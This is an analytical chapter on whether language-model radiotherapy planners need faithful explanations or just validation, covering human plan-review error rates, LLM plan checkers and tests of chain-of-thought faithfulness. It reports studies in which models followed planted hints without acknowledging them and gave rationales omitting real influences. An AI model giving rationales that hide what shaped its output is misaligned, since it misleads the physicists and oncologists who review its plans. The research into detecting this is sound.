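A patient who gets a good plan is no worse off if nobody knows why the language model proposed it. Some writers on medical AI therefore think hospitals should test a system thoroughly and check its output, and worry much less about the reasons for it. Radiotherapy suits this view well because hospitals already check every plan before treatment.

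### The case for validation

Medicine relies on many treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong.

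*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current methods of explaining AI are unlikely to bring trust or transparency to decisions about individual patients, and recommends rigorous validation instead. The paper predates language model planners, but the hint tests suggest that they have a similar weakness. If a model acknowledges hints in 70% of cases, a physicist reading one rationale can't tell whether it belongs to the other 30%. In Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues similarly warn that such explanations create a false sense of insight, which they call "ersatz understanding".

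A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia illustrates the disagreement. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it gave people with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. A defender of validation would reply that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care, because nobody had tested it for that.

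Validation covers only the use that somebody tested. The SAGE study included patients with a single metastasis from one hospital, so it provides some evidence about similar patients but very little about someone with three tumours near the brainstem. Proper validation would include several hospitals, a comparison with ordinary planning on new patients, and fresh audits as the software and the clinic change. None of the language model planners described so far has gone through all of these steps.

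### Rudin's reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts explanations added to black boxes, but concludes that developers should instead build models people can understand. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model.

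An interpretable planner might follow a written rule such as "if coverage is below 95% and the 12 Gy volume is below 9 cc, raise the target's priority by a fifth". A physicist could predict the planner's next change and notice that the rule ignores the brainstem. She would not need to ask whether the planner's explanation was faithful, because the rule itself would produce the change.

Whether this is practical depends on how good the plans produced by such rules are. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed the search methods in Miao and colleagues' tests, but those methods are not the readable rules Rudin has in mind, and someone may still write rules that produce good plans. For now, a hospital that insisted on readable rules might have to accept worse plans.

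Rudin's argument is also weaker for planning than for predicting risk. A doctor can't check a predicted risk of 4.2% against the patient in front of her. Although it may be unclear why the model chose a plan, a physicist can inspect every objective and priority in it, and the planning system calculates the resulting dose for that patient.

Mesinovic and colleagues think language models may not have to trade performance for explainability. They would require tools that advise clinicians to give a step-by-step rationale cross-referenced to guidelines, and systems that suggest treatments autonomously to be fully transparent. But a planner could meet the first requirement with a rationale that had no effect on the plan.

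Grote argues, more usefully, in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem when it stops people from ensuring that a model works beyond the cases it was built on, or from making good decisions with it. Checking each plan partly addresses the first problem, because the dose figures are for the new patient. Whether it addresses the second depends on how well the reviewers check the plans.

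### How a hospital checks a plan

*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's minimum checks for radiotherapy plans. The person who made the plan first compares the dose figures with the clinical goals. The radiation oncologist is responsible for the plan's quality, including the outlines of the target and organs. A medical physicist then reviews the plan before the first session and confirms, among other things, that it matches the prescription and uses the right scan. A second dose calculation should agree with the first to within 5%.

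For treatments with complex beams, staff also test the plan on the machine, typically by delivering it to a detector and comparing the measured dose with the calculated one. Finally, the radiation therapists who operate the machine check the patient's identity, the side of the body to be treated and the approvals.

| Check | Planner errors it can catch | Planner errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
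| Dose goals | The model stops at 93% coverage, or claims to have met a goal that it missed | The goal itself is wrong |
| Independent dose calculation | Few, since it mainly tests the dose calculator | A poor plan whose dose the software calculated correctly |
| Physics plan review | The dose differs from the prescription, or the plan uses the wrong scan | Anything the physicist has no document to compare with |
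| Measurement on the machine | The settings lead to beams too intricate for the machine to deliver accurately | A poor plan that the machine delivers exactly |
| Oncologist's approval | The plan makes a trade-off that doesn't suit the patient | A better plan exists, but nobody showed it to her |

The independent calculation and the measurement test whether the patient would receive the dose shown on the screen. They provide almost no evidence about whether the language model chose that dose sensibly, so checking that choice depends mainly on the goals and on human review.

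Radiosurgery also offers fewer chances to catch a mistake. For treatments with many sessions, Xia and colleagues recommend checking the plan again during the first weekly check. They allow departments to skip the weekly check when there is only one session, as there was for every patient in the SAGE study.

### How often reviewers catch errors

In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) judged which of 15 common checks could have caught each incident that staff at two clinics had reported. Most of the incidents were potentially severe. Physics plan review could have caught 63% of them, and no other check reached 50%. A combination of seven checks could have caught 97%. Measuring complex plans on the machine before treatment added little. These estimates assume that the person doing the check notices the problem.

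People often miss errors when they check a plan. *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) examined three years of potentially serious near misses at one institution. Of 125 detectable errors that reached the physics review, the physicists caught 47, or 38%. The true rate could be higher, since physicists may fix some errors without reporting them, or lower, since the records omit errors that nobody found.

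Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know how many there are. In Gopan, Smith and colleagues' *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (2018), eight physicists reviewed mock charts and caught the error in 67% of 113 opportunities (95% confidence interval 58–75%). They caught 92% of the cases where the planned dose differed from the prescription. Nobody caught the use of the wrong scan, but so few reviews included that error that the true detection rate could be as high as 39%. Physicists who know they are in a study may look harder than they would in a busy clinic.

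In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) studied a case closer to that of a language model planner. They planted errors in plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automated system developed at the MD Anderson Cancer Center. Eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) when they reviewed plans in their usual way. Two weeks later, with a 90-item checklist and a new set of plans, they caught 35 of 40 (88%). Some of the gain may have come from practice. In a second experiment, trainees randomly assigned to use a shortened checklist caught 70% of errors and those assigned to work without one caught 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

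Without the checklist, the physicists caught only 25% of plans whose overall dose was scaled too high or too low. This was their weakest result and the most important one for this view. The checklist raised the rate to 75%.

Doctors miss errors too. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) cites a study of chart rounds, the meetings where physicians review one another's plans, in which 45% of simulated errors went undetected. Reviewers may also notice an error and fail to stop it. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), one radiation therapist named every planted scan error aloud but then got distracted and approved all the scans.

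None of these experiments used a language model planner. The rates should carry over reasonably well to errors that look the same in the finished plan, regardless of their source. They may not hold if the planner makes unfamiliar errors, or if its text convinces the reviewer that the plan is sound.

### Errors that meet every goal

A plan can meet its dose goals because someone entered the wrong planning instructions. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used the Radiation Planning Assistant to plan 20 prostate treatments. For four patients, they deliberately entered a safety margin of 3 mm on all sides of the target, instead of the 4 mm behind it and 6 mm elsewhere required by the department's rules. The plans met every coverage goal for the target as entered. For the correct target, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate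 volume was 56.2 Gy, below the goal of 57 Gy.

Five physicists reviewed the plans without the form that recorded the margin, because the researchers assumed that reviewers often don't see it. Two never commented on margins and so missed all four margin errors. The other three caught all four but passed only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct plans. A reviewer who objects to most plans is a poor safeguard, because colleagues will soon learn to ignore her. Wrong prescriptions were easier to spot. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of them, though their separate counts for the two halves of the study could also imply 67%.

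The study also provides some evidence on whether a rationale would help. In half of the plans, each target's name included its margin status, so targets with the wrong margin were labelled "NonStandardMargin". The labels made no difference to the results. Court and colleagues suggest that the physicists did not expect to find such information in a name. If a planner's rationale mentioned a 3 mm margin, the reviewer might likewise not read it or think to compare it with the rules. The researchers prefer to give each hospital default margins and to alert users when they change one.

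A rationale is more useful when the planner has misread an instruction. Suppose a physicist asks for less dose "on the left", meaning the left parotid, and the planner tightens the limit on the left cochlea. The new plan still meets every goal. If the planner outputs "I lowered the limit for the left cochlea, as you asked," she will see the mistake immediately. The sentence only has to state the request as the model applied it, not explain why the model chose a particular number. Ordinary software can print the changed setting beside it in case the text is wrong.

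The hardest case is a plan that meets every limit but not the patient's priorities. Suppose plan A has a 12 Gy volume of 5 cc and an average cochlear dose of 3.9 Gy, while plan B has 8 cc and 2 Gy. Both meet limits of 10 cc and 4 Gy. An oncologist might choose plan A for most patients but plan B for someone who is already deaf in the other ear. SAGE stops at the first plan that meets the goals, so she would probably see only one of them. Validation would not reveal the problem if the researchers scored plans against the same limits.

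Xia and colleagues recommend that the planner discuss a compromise with the oncologist when the goals cannot be met. When every goal has been met, nothing prompts that discussion. If the oncologist read in a rationale that the plan prioritizes the brain over hearing, she could ask for an alternative, even if the rationale misdescribed how the model chose. But the model has no basis for mentioning the patient's deafness if that information was never in its input. Showing her the plan alongside an alternative would be more reliable.

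The same distinctions apply after an incident. If somebody entered the wrong margin, the saved form shows the error and the model's reasons add nothing. If the planner misread a request, the rationale may show where "left parotid" became "left cochlea", and investigators can check this by running the request again several times. They should be careful about giving the rationale to another language model as reliable evidence. Ding and colleagues describe work in which such models analysed the causes of radiotherapy incidents and agreed with human experts over 90% of the time. But if an incident report repeats a planner's false explanation of its own behaviour, the model analysing the report may accept it.

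### Language models as plan checkers

Since human reviewers miss many errors, developers have tried to automate part of the checking. Software without a language model already helps with some errors. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* (2016) reports that physicists found 67% fewer errors in the reference dose after their department introduced a plan-checking tool. Prescription errors stayed common because staff copied prescriptions by hand from another document. A language model could in principle read that document and compare it with the plan.

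Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans*, built a checker around a Meta language model at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up relevant records and gives them to the model before it writes. The model in this checker calls two tools and summarises their results. One tool finds similar past plans and estimates how the new plan ranks among them, and the other compares each dose figure with its limit in the clinical protocol.

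The ranking starts from a single score. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents zeros, it is

score = (∏ 100 × xᵢ / Lᵢ)^(1/n)

where xᵢ is a dose figure, Lᵢ is its limit and n is the number of figures. This is a geometric mean of the figures as percentages of their limits. Cui and colleagues say that it keeps one large violation from disappearing among low values, but it actually hides the violation more than an ordinary average would. If four figures are at 50% of their limits and one is at 150%, the ordinary average is 70 and the geometric mean is 62. The separate limit check would still flag the violation.

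The figures listed for the nine protocols also cover only doses to healthy organs. A plan that underdosed the tumour would tend to score better on them, so this system could not replace a check of target coverage.

Cui and colleagues report that the language model's summaries agreed 100% with the system's own tools in their final test, which used 62 plans they had set aside. (They put another 579 in the knowledge base, which brings the total to 641, more than the 614 they say they collected.) This shows that the model copied the rankings and violations correctly, which matters because a checker that misreported them would be dangerous. The test did not measure how many bad plans the system would catch. Nobody planted errors or asked clinicians to judge the results, and Cui and colleagues leave clinical validation for future work.

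The limit check is the part that provides assurance, and it would work equally well without the language model. It is also independent of whatever planner made the plan, because it applies fixed rules to the calculated dose. A checker that relies on a language model's judgement is different. The chance that a bad plan gets through is

P(planner errs) × P(checker misses the error, given that the planner made it)

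Suppose a planner makes a serious error in 5 of every 100 plans, and a checker misses 20% of errors in general. If it misses the planner's errors at that rate, one of every 100 plans gets through with a serious error. But if both use the same model and misread ambiguous requests in the same way, the checker might miss 80% of the planner's errors, and four would get through. Developers would have to test the checker on errors the planner had actually made, because a test on randomly planted errors would not reveal this problem.

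Using a different company's model as the checker might help, but shared inputs could matter more. If the planner and checker both read a goals list with the wrong margin, say 3 mm, both could approve the plan even if the models are unrelated. The checker should get the goals from the original prescription and the department's rules. It should also assess the plan before it receives the planner's rationale, which might lead it to make the same mistake.

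Hospitals apply similar reasoning to people. When a department's only physicist has made the plan, Xia and colleagues recommend that a dosimetrist review it independently and that the second dose calculation use a method outside the planning system. However, independence can contribute to false alarms, as it did when some of Court and colleagues' physicists recreated the margins in other software, which drew them slightly differently. An independent checker needs a tolerance for such harmless differences, and hospitals would have to set it by testing both correct and faulty plans.

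## Do the stated reasons drive the output?

A hospital can check every dose in a plan without learning whether the planner's stated reasons influenced the plan. Two groups reported tests of this in 2026, using language models that answered medical examination questions. Both found that removing a piece of evidence the model had cited usually left its answer unchanged. However, the same method can give a low score to a model that reports its reasons accurately. The score depends heavily on what the researchers removed and what they compared the results with.

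### What the researchers blacked out

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latest public versions at the time, on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model had to answer in up to five steps, each with a reason and a short, exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

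They removed a passage of the question, though they describe this as removing a reasoning step. The model then answered the altered question without access to its earlier reasoning. The test therefore shows whether the cited passage mattered to the answer, but it can't show whether the written reasoning did. Jia and Mu tested that by corrupting a model's own text.

The cited fact could also remain elsewhere in the question. In the published example, a six-month-old boy has repeated infections, light-colored skin and silver hair, which point to a rare immune disorder. One step quotes the words "recurrent bacterial infections". With those words blacked out, the next sentence still states that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so even a model that relied heavily on the infections would have lost almost no information.

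| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers before any redaction | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Redactions that changed the answer | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Redactions that turned a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| Redactions that turned a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Answers that followed a wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Answers that acknowledged a wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

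Removing steps harmed more answers than it corrected, and average accuracy fell for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the third and fourth rows that removal helped more often than it harmed, which they take as a sign that the reasons were often unfaithful. But the two rows have very different denominators, because ChatGPT-5 gave only 8 wrong answers, Claude 14 and Gemini 11. For ChatGPT-5, a 5% loss on 92 right answers is about 4.6 answers, while a 31% gain on 8 wrong ones is about 2.5. The paper's text gives Claude's fall in accuracy as one percentage point and a table gives it as eight; the rates above fit the table. With so few wrong answers, only ChatGPT-5's difference between the two rates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

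### Hints and answer positions

In the same study, Afolabi and colleagues tried to mislead the models through the order of the options. Each prompt opened with three solved questions whose right answer was always B, the kind of pattern that had misled GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023. When the right answer to the new question was not B, the models picked B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. None of them mentioned the pattern, but it hadn't changed their answers, so their explanations didn't omit a real influence. The researchers suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that MedQA questions may be too straightforward for this bias to matter.

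An explicit hint, a line stating that a particular option was correct, had a much larger effect. When that option was wrong, accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. No answer from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged it in 51 of 100 answers, but followed it about as often with an acknowledgement (80.4%) as without one (79.6%). An acknowledgement would at least have let a reader see where the answer came from.

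These acknowledgement rates are probably too low. The software searched for set phrases containing the word "hint", so a model that wrote "the question states that the answer is B" would have scored zero. The prompt also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning. A line that declares the correct answer is also closer to an instruction than a suggestion.

A planner should usually follow a physicist's instructions. But if she mentions a setting in passing, the planner could adopt it and then present it in the rationale as the result of an independent look at the doses. The hint results make this a realistic concern for a conversational planner, though they are poor evidence of how often it would happen.

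### The share of cited concepts that matter

Bolla and colleagues, whose question about a newborn with a heart defect appeared earlier, ran a similar ablation test on six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted the mention of one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score for a question q and a model m is

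CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q \ c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

Here C is the set of cited concepts, A(q) is the answer to the full question, and A(q \ c) is the answer to the question with concept c deleted. Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. If a model cites five concepts and its answer changes when one of them is deleted, but not when any of the others is, the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

The reported average was 23.3%, so a typical answer depended on little more than one of its five cited concepts. Correct answers scored lower (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts, then add respectable clinical reasons.

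The table also includes a result from another part of the study, which measured how often the answer changed when GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail.

| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | The same, for right answers | The same, for wrong answers | Rewordings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 23% | 35% | 16% |
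| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 30% | 52% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 41% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 21% | 36% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

The first column averages 25%, slightly more than the headline figure. Both it and the last column raise questions about what the score measures.

### A used finding can score zero

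Suppose an examination question describes a patient with pain that has moved to the lower right abdomen, tenderness there, and a scan showing an inflamed appendix. A model answers "appendicitis" and cites all three findings. Suppose we also know that the model's whole procedure is to check for each finding and answer "appendicitis" if at least one is present.

The model's rationale is then entirely accurate, because the model checked for the pain, the tenderness and the scan, and each counted towards the answer. But when a researcher deletes any one of them, the other two remain and the answer stays the same, so the model scores 0 out of 3. The answer would change only if the researcher deleted all three findings together.

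A model that required any two of the findings would also score zero, while one that required all three would score 3 out of 3. The score therefore depends on how much spare evidence the question contains as well as on how faithful the rationale is. Examination questions tend to contain a lot of spare evidence because their writers want the right answer to be defensible. This could make correct answers score lower than incorrect ones even if the model took no shortcut.

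Some of the other results fit this explanation. Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, so different findings in a question may well support the same diagnosis, although some of the disagreement may only be different wording for the same concept. Cited symptoms mattered less often than anatomical findings (19.2% against 31.8%), perhaps because a case often lists several symptoms of one disease. Bolla and colleagues accept that their method can leave redundant cues intact.

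Deleting findings in combination would help. Three findings give seven combinations, which is manageable, but five give 31 and ten give 1,023. An additional test that needs fewer runs is to show the model one finding alone and see whether it still reaches the answer. In the appendicitis example, every finding would pass. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses both deletion and this test on the sentences in a model's reasoning, across 16 models. On school mathematics problems, removing a single sentence changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's result 54% of the time, far more than the 11% that Afolabi and colleagues found by redacting medical questions. The tests removed different things, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But a larger effect in mathematics makes sense, because each line of a calculation tends to depend on the one before it, while symptoms add separate evidence for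 a diagnosis.

Showing one finding alone also has a weakness. A model given only "tenderness in the lower right abdomen" and five options may pick appendicitis because no other option fits.

### Answers that change anyway

The opposite mistake is to attribute a change to the deletion when the answer would have changed anyway. Averaged over the six models, harmless rewording changed 22.5% of answers, nearly as many as deleting a cited concept. For GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and OpenBioLLM-8B, rewording changed the answer more often than deletion did. Deletion changed clearly more answers than rewording only for DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, by 19, 13 and 9 percentage points.

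Rewording is an imperfect baseline because it alters every sentence, while a deletion alters only a few words, and it may accidentally lose information. Still, calling a concept causal requires showing that deleting it changes the output more than an edit that shouldn't matter.

This makes the newborn's case less convincing. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the researchers deleted the heart defect, which they counted as proof that the defect had mattered. But it also changed its answer for one of the three rewordings. The researchers also counted DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism (underactive parathyroid glands) as causal, although both are the model's conclusions and neither appears in the case as printed. Unless the researchers also edited the answer options, those deletions removed nothing, and the changes that followed were noise.

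Noise could also explain why wrong answers score higher. A model tends to be wrong on questions where it is unsure, and an unsure model may switch answers after any edit or none. If g is the chance that a deletion itself changes the answer and n is the chance that the answer would have changed anyway, then, treating the two as independent, the observed rate is about

1 − (1 − g)(1 − n)

Suppose the real effect, g, is 0.15 for both right and wrong answers. If right answers change by themselves 7% of the time and wrong ones 29%, the observed rates are 0.21 and 0.40. These match the published figures, even though this example assumes no difference in faithfulness.

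I chose the values of g and n to fit, so the match is no evidence that they are correct, but they are plausible. They imply that about 12% of answers change by themselves over the study's mix of right and wrong answers. When the researchers asked each question ten times, about 12% of the replies differed from the model's usual answer. Bolla and colleagues also found that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower it scored on their measure (a correlation of −0.466). They interpret this as a sign of stable shortcuts, but unstable answers would produce the same correlation if they inflated the score.

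The redaction study shows a similar pattern. ChatGPT-5's figures imply that redaction changed its right answers 5% of the time and its eight wrong ones roughly two-thirds of the time. A model that changes its wrong answers that often will sometimes switch to the right one, which is a more ordinary explanation of the rescues than that redaction removed an unfaithful reason.

Separating these explanations would require running the unaltered question repeatedly and reporting the results separately for right and wrong answers. Neither study reports that comparison. Their results support a weaker claim than the headlines suggest, which is that many cited findings are not individually necessary for the answer, and a reader can't tell from the text which ones are.

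### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incomplete rationales for unfaithful ones. A rationale that omits the hint may still describe other factors that contributed to the output.

The first experiment reproduced the usual result. Three small models from Meta and Google answered general reasoning questions that came with one of three hints: a remark that a Stanford professor favored an option, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time in every setting.

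They then ran two other tests on the same silent rationales. In the first, they replaced the whole rationale with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares. In the second, they altered the model so that it "unlearned" one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the rationales contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. This test is lenient, because a rationale passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer.

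A further experiment gave the models more chances to mention the hint. If n sampled rationales lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, this reached almost 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models, and it hardly rose for any of the three with the metadata or the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign that the model had the hint in mind all along and often lacked the room to say so.

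The arithmetic allows a duller reading. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its rationales, at random, will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time. One that mentions it in 0.2% of them will do so only 3% of the time. Different base rates are therefore enough to produce both the steep curve and the flat ones. In any case a physicist sees one rationale, not sixteen. (A developer could make use of the result, though, by generating many rationales in the background and searching them for influences that the displayed one leaves out.)

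Their best evidence comes from splitting the hint's effect into two parts. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain of thought c, and let x′ and c′ be the hinted versions. Then

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose a planner has a 20% chance of setting the priority to 140. Adding a remark that a colleague usually chooses 140 while keeping the original reasoning raises the chance to 50%, a direct effect of 30 points. Leaving out the remark but pasting in the reasoning the planner wrote after reading it raises the chance from 20% to 45%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects clearly above zero for all three small models when they used the professor's hint, even though the pasted reasoning never mentioned the hint.

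The text therefore had some influence on the output, and it is wrong to call such rationales mere decoration. But this should not reassure the physicist much. The planner in the example wrote an argument that leads to 140 because a colleague likes 140. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, the argument is causally relevant but incomplete, because it omits the colleague's preference, which she most needed to know about.

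The objection is strongest against studies that treat every rationale that omits an influence as false. An easy remedy is to ask the model directly which remarks influenced its choice, then test whether the answer is right. The objection is weaker when the omitted hint decided the outcome, because even a three-sentence explanation has room for "you told me the answer was B."

Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They report that the language model they used to judge whether a rationale mentioned the hint was right in only 36% of the cases it flagged and found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on rationales that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

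### From examination questions to machines that act

Apart from the school mathematics problems, this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed ways of scoring clinical reasoning and found only one clinical study that used ablation to test stated reasons, also on multiple-choice questions. The review doesn't claim to be exhaustive. It also cites work in which a leading model's examination results only weakly predicted its results on real clinical cases.

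Small influences are easier to detect in a planner's output than in an examination answer, because a number can shift slightly, say from a priority of 140 to 131, whereas an examination answer stays at B until the evidence is strong enough to change it. But redundancy is a bigger problem for the planner, because it sees the same facts several times, in the dose table, the list of goals and the record of earlier attempts.

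No one appears to have published an ablation or hint test on a language model planner for radiotherapy or surgery. The SAGE study counted phrases in the planner's text but did not alter them. The closest tests involve simulated robots and cars controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, write reasoning, then output movements.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, in 100 simulated episodes. In one version they reversed the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release". In others they supplied correct reasoning, gibberish or no text. The robot completed 86% of its tasks with the model's own reasoning and between 87% and 91% with the substitutes, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

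The text did affect the movements. Replacing the robot's written reasoning changed the command to the gripper in 18.6% to 26.7% of the stretches of movement tested, depending on the substitute text. But the command didn't change in the direction the words implied, and reversing "grasp" and "release" altered fewer commands than gibberish did. In a larger set of runs with unaltered text, the robot's fingers moved as stated after only 9.0% of its stated intentions to grasp or release. They moved the opposite way after 14.9% and did not detectably move after the rest. Some of the cases without detectable movement may be harmless, because the robot writes new reasoning every ten steps and may state an intention before it reaches the object.

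Changing the driving model's reasoning, by contrast, did change its actions. The model was turning left at a junction where the left-turn arrow was yellow, but it planned to continue because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. Across 300 difficult driving scenes, a tool that steered the model towards correct reasoning cut the collision rate from 15.33% to 10.67%. Whether stated reasons drive the output can therefore differ between models, so a hospital cannot rely on a test of a different model.

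The answer can differ even for the same model. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) also used DeepThinkVLA, but gave it a wrong instruction, such as to turn on a box of cream cheese when the task was to turn on the stove. They then inserted the reasoning that the model writes when given the right instruction. Over ten tasks, this recovered 47.8 of the roughly 86 percentage points of success lost to the wrong instruction. They had fixed their main test and its prediction in advance, which makes the result more convincing.

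The two results are compatible. When the instruction named the wrong object, the right one appeared only in the inserted reasoning. In Karnik and colleagues' episodes, the robot still had a correct instruction and a view of the scene, so it could manage without the reasoning text. As in the appendicitis example, whether a reason seems to matter depends on what other information the model can use.

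*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that teaching a robot model to imitate written reasoning did not make it more robust when conditions changed. Its performance fell by 32.0 percentage points, compared with 31.6 for a model without reasoning. The paper concludes that training must also reward the reasoning and actions together for completing the task. Karnik and colleagues tested a version of the model trained this way and still found only a loose connection between its words and its movements.

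### A test for dose planners

A similar test on a dose planner would be fairly easy, because the researcher can stop at the next setting and doesn't need to compute a new plan. The next setting is also a better measure than whether the task succeeds, because a system can finish its task equally well after its individual actions have changed, as the robot arm did, and a planner has up to ten rounds to correct a bad step.

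The researcher first picks one round from a log and holds fixed everything the model received: goals, current doses, earlier settings and any messages from the physicist. For the invented patient, coverage was 93% and the 12 Gy volume was 8 cc, against a limit of 10 cc. The planner wrote that there were 2 cc to spare and raised the target's priority from 100 to 140.

Next, the researcher changes the constraint that the rationale cites. Altering the limit is better than altering the dose, because a false dose might contradict the earlier attempts or be physically impossible, while a limit is just a number that somebody chose. Suppose she lowers it to 8.5 cc, which leaves 0.5 cc to spare. She has to change it everywhere, including in the planner's own earlier remarks, or the old value will still be evident, as the infant's infections were. Before running anything, she writes down the result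 that the rationale implies, here a smaller increase in priority.

She then runs the original prompt, the altered prompt, and a reworded version of the original with the same facts, 50 times each. The table shows invented results for two planners that give the same rationale for the original prompt. The standard deviation (the typical spread between runs) is in brackets.

| Prompt | Planner A: average next priority | Planner B: average next priority |
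|---|---|---|
| Original, limit 10 cc | 138 (8) | 138 (8) |
| Reworded, limit 10 cc | 137 (8) | 139 (8) |
| Altered, limit 8.5 cc | 112 (12) | 136 (9) |

The standard error of a difference between two averages is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. For planner A, the lower limit reduced the priority by 26, with a standard error of about 2, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 22 to 30. Rewording changed the priority by only 1. The limit therefore affected planner A's output, as described in its rationale.

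Planner B's priority fell by 2, with an interval from a fall of about 5 to a rise of about 1. It wrote the same sentence about spare volume but would have chosen almost the same setting even if there had been hardly any spare volume. In the invented patient, a priority of 140 produced a 12 Gy volume of 9 cc, which would break the lower limit.

A single run of each prompt could easily have missed this. With a standard deviation of 8, two runs of the same prompt differ by more than 12 about 29% of the time (if the settings follow a bell curve). Someone who ran planner B once before the change and once after might see 142 and then 129, and wrongly conclude that it had responded cautiously.

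Planner B's result still needs a follow-up. The planner may have learned in training that 10 cc is the usual limit and ignored the limit in the prompt, or it may have been continuing a rising trend in its earlier settings. Deleting those earlier settings and repeating the runs would test the second possibility. If several constraints could each limit the priority, the researcher should also relax or tighten them in pairs, for the same reason that deleting one sign of appendicitis was not enough.

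Jia and Mu's method would alter the planner's own sentence, which tests a separate question: whether the text itself affects the plan. If planner A responds to a new limit but not to a false sentence about spare volume, its rationale is right about the cause even though the text played no part in the calculation. That would be fine for a physicist, who wants to know what the planner responds to and doesn't particularly need the text to affect the plan.

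The researcher can use the same frozen round for a hint test by adding a remark that a colleague usually sets the priority to 140. Suppose planner B chooses exactly 140 in 15 of 50 runs without the remark and in 35 of 50 with it. The remark then accounts for roughly 20 of the 35, although nobody can tell which 20. If only 6 of the rationales mention the remark, it changed the choice in at least 14 runs whose rationales don't mention it. Allowing for chance, the 20 could be from 11 to 29, so there could be as few as 5 such runs. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks the planner to list every remark that influenced it would address Zaman and Srivastava's objection.

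One round from one patient is weak evidence, so the researcher would need a few dozen rounds, including late ones where several doses are close to their limits. Even then, a good result would apply only to the constraints she changed. The work involves no patients and no dose calculation. SAGE would be a convenient place to start because Nusrat and colleagues ran both of its models on their institution's own computers and could replay a recorded round with the same model that produced it.

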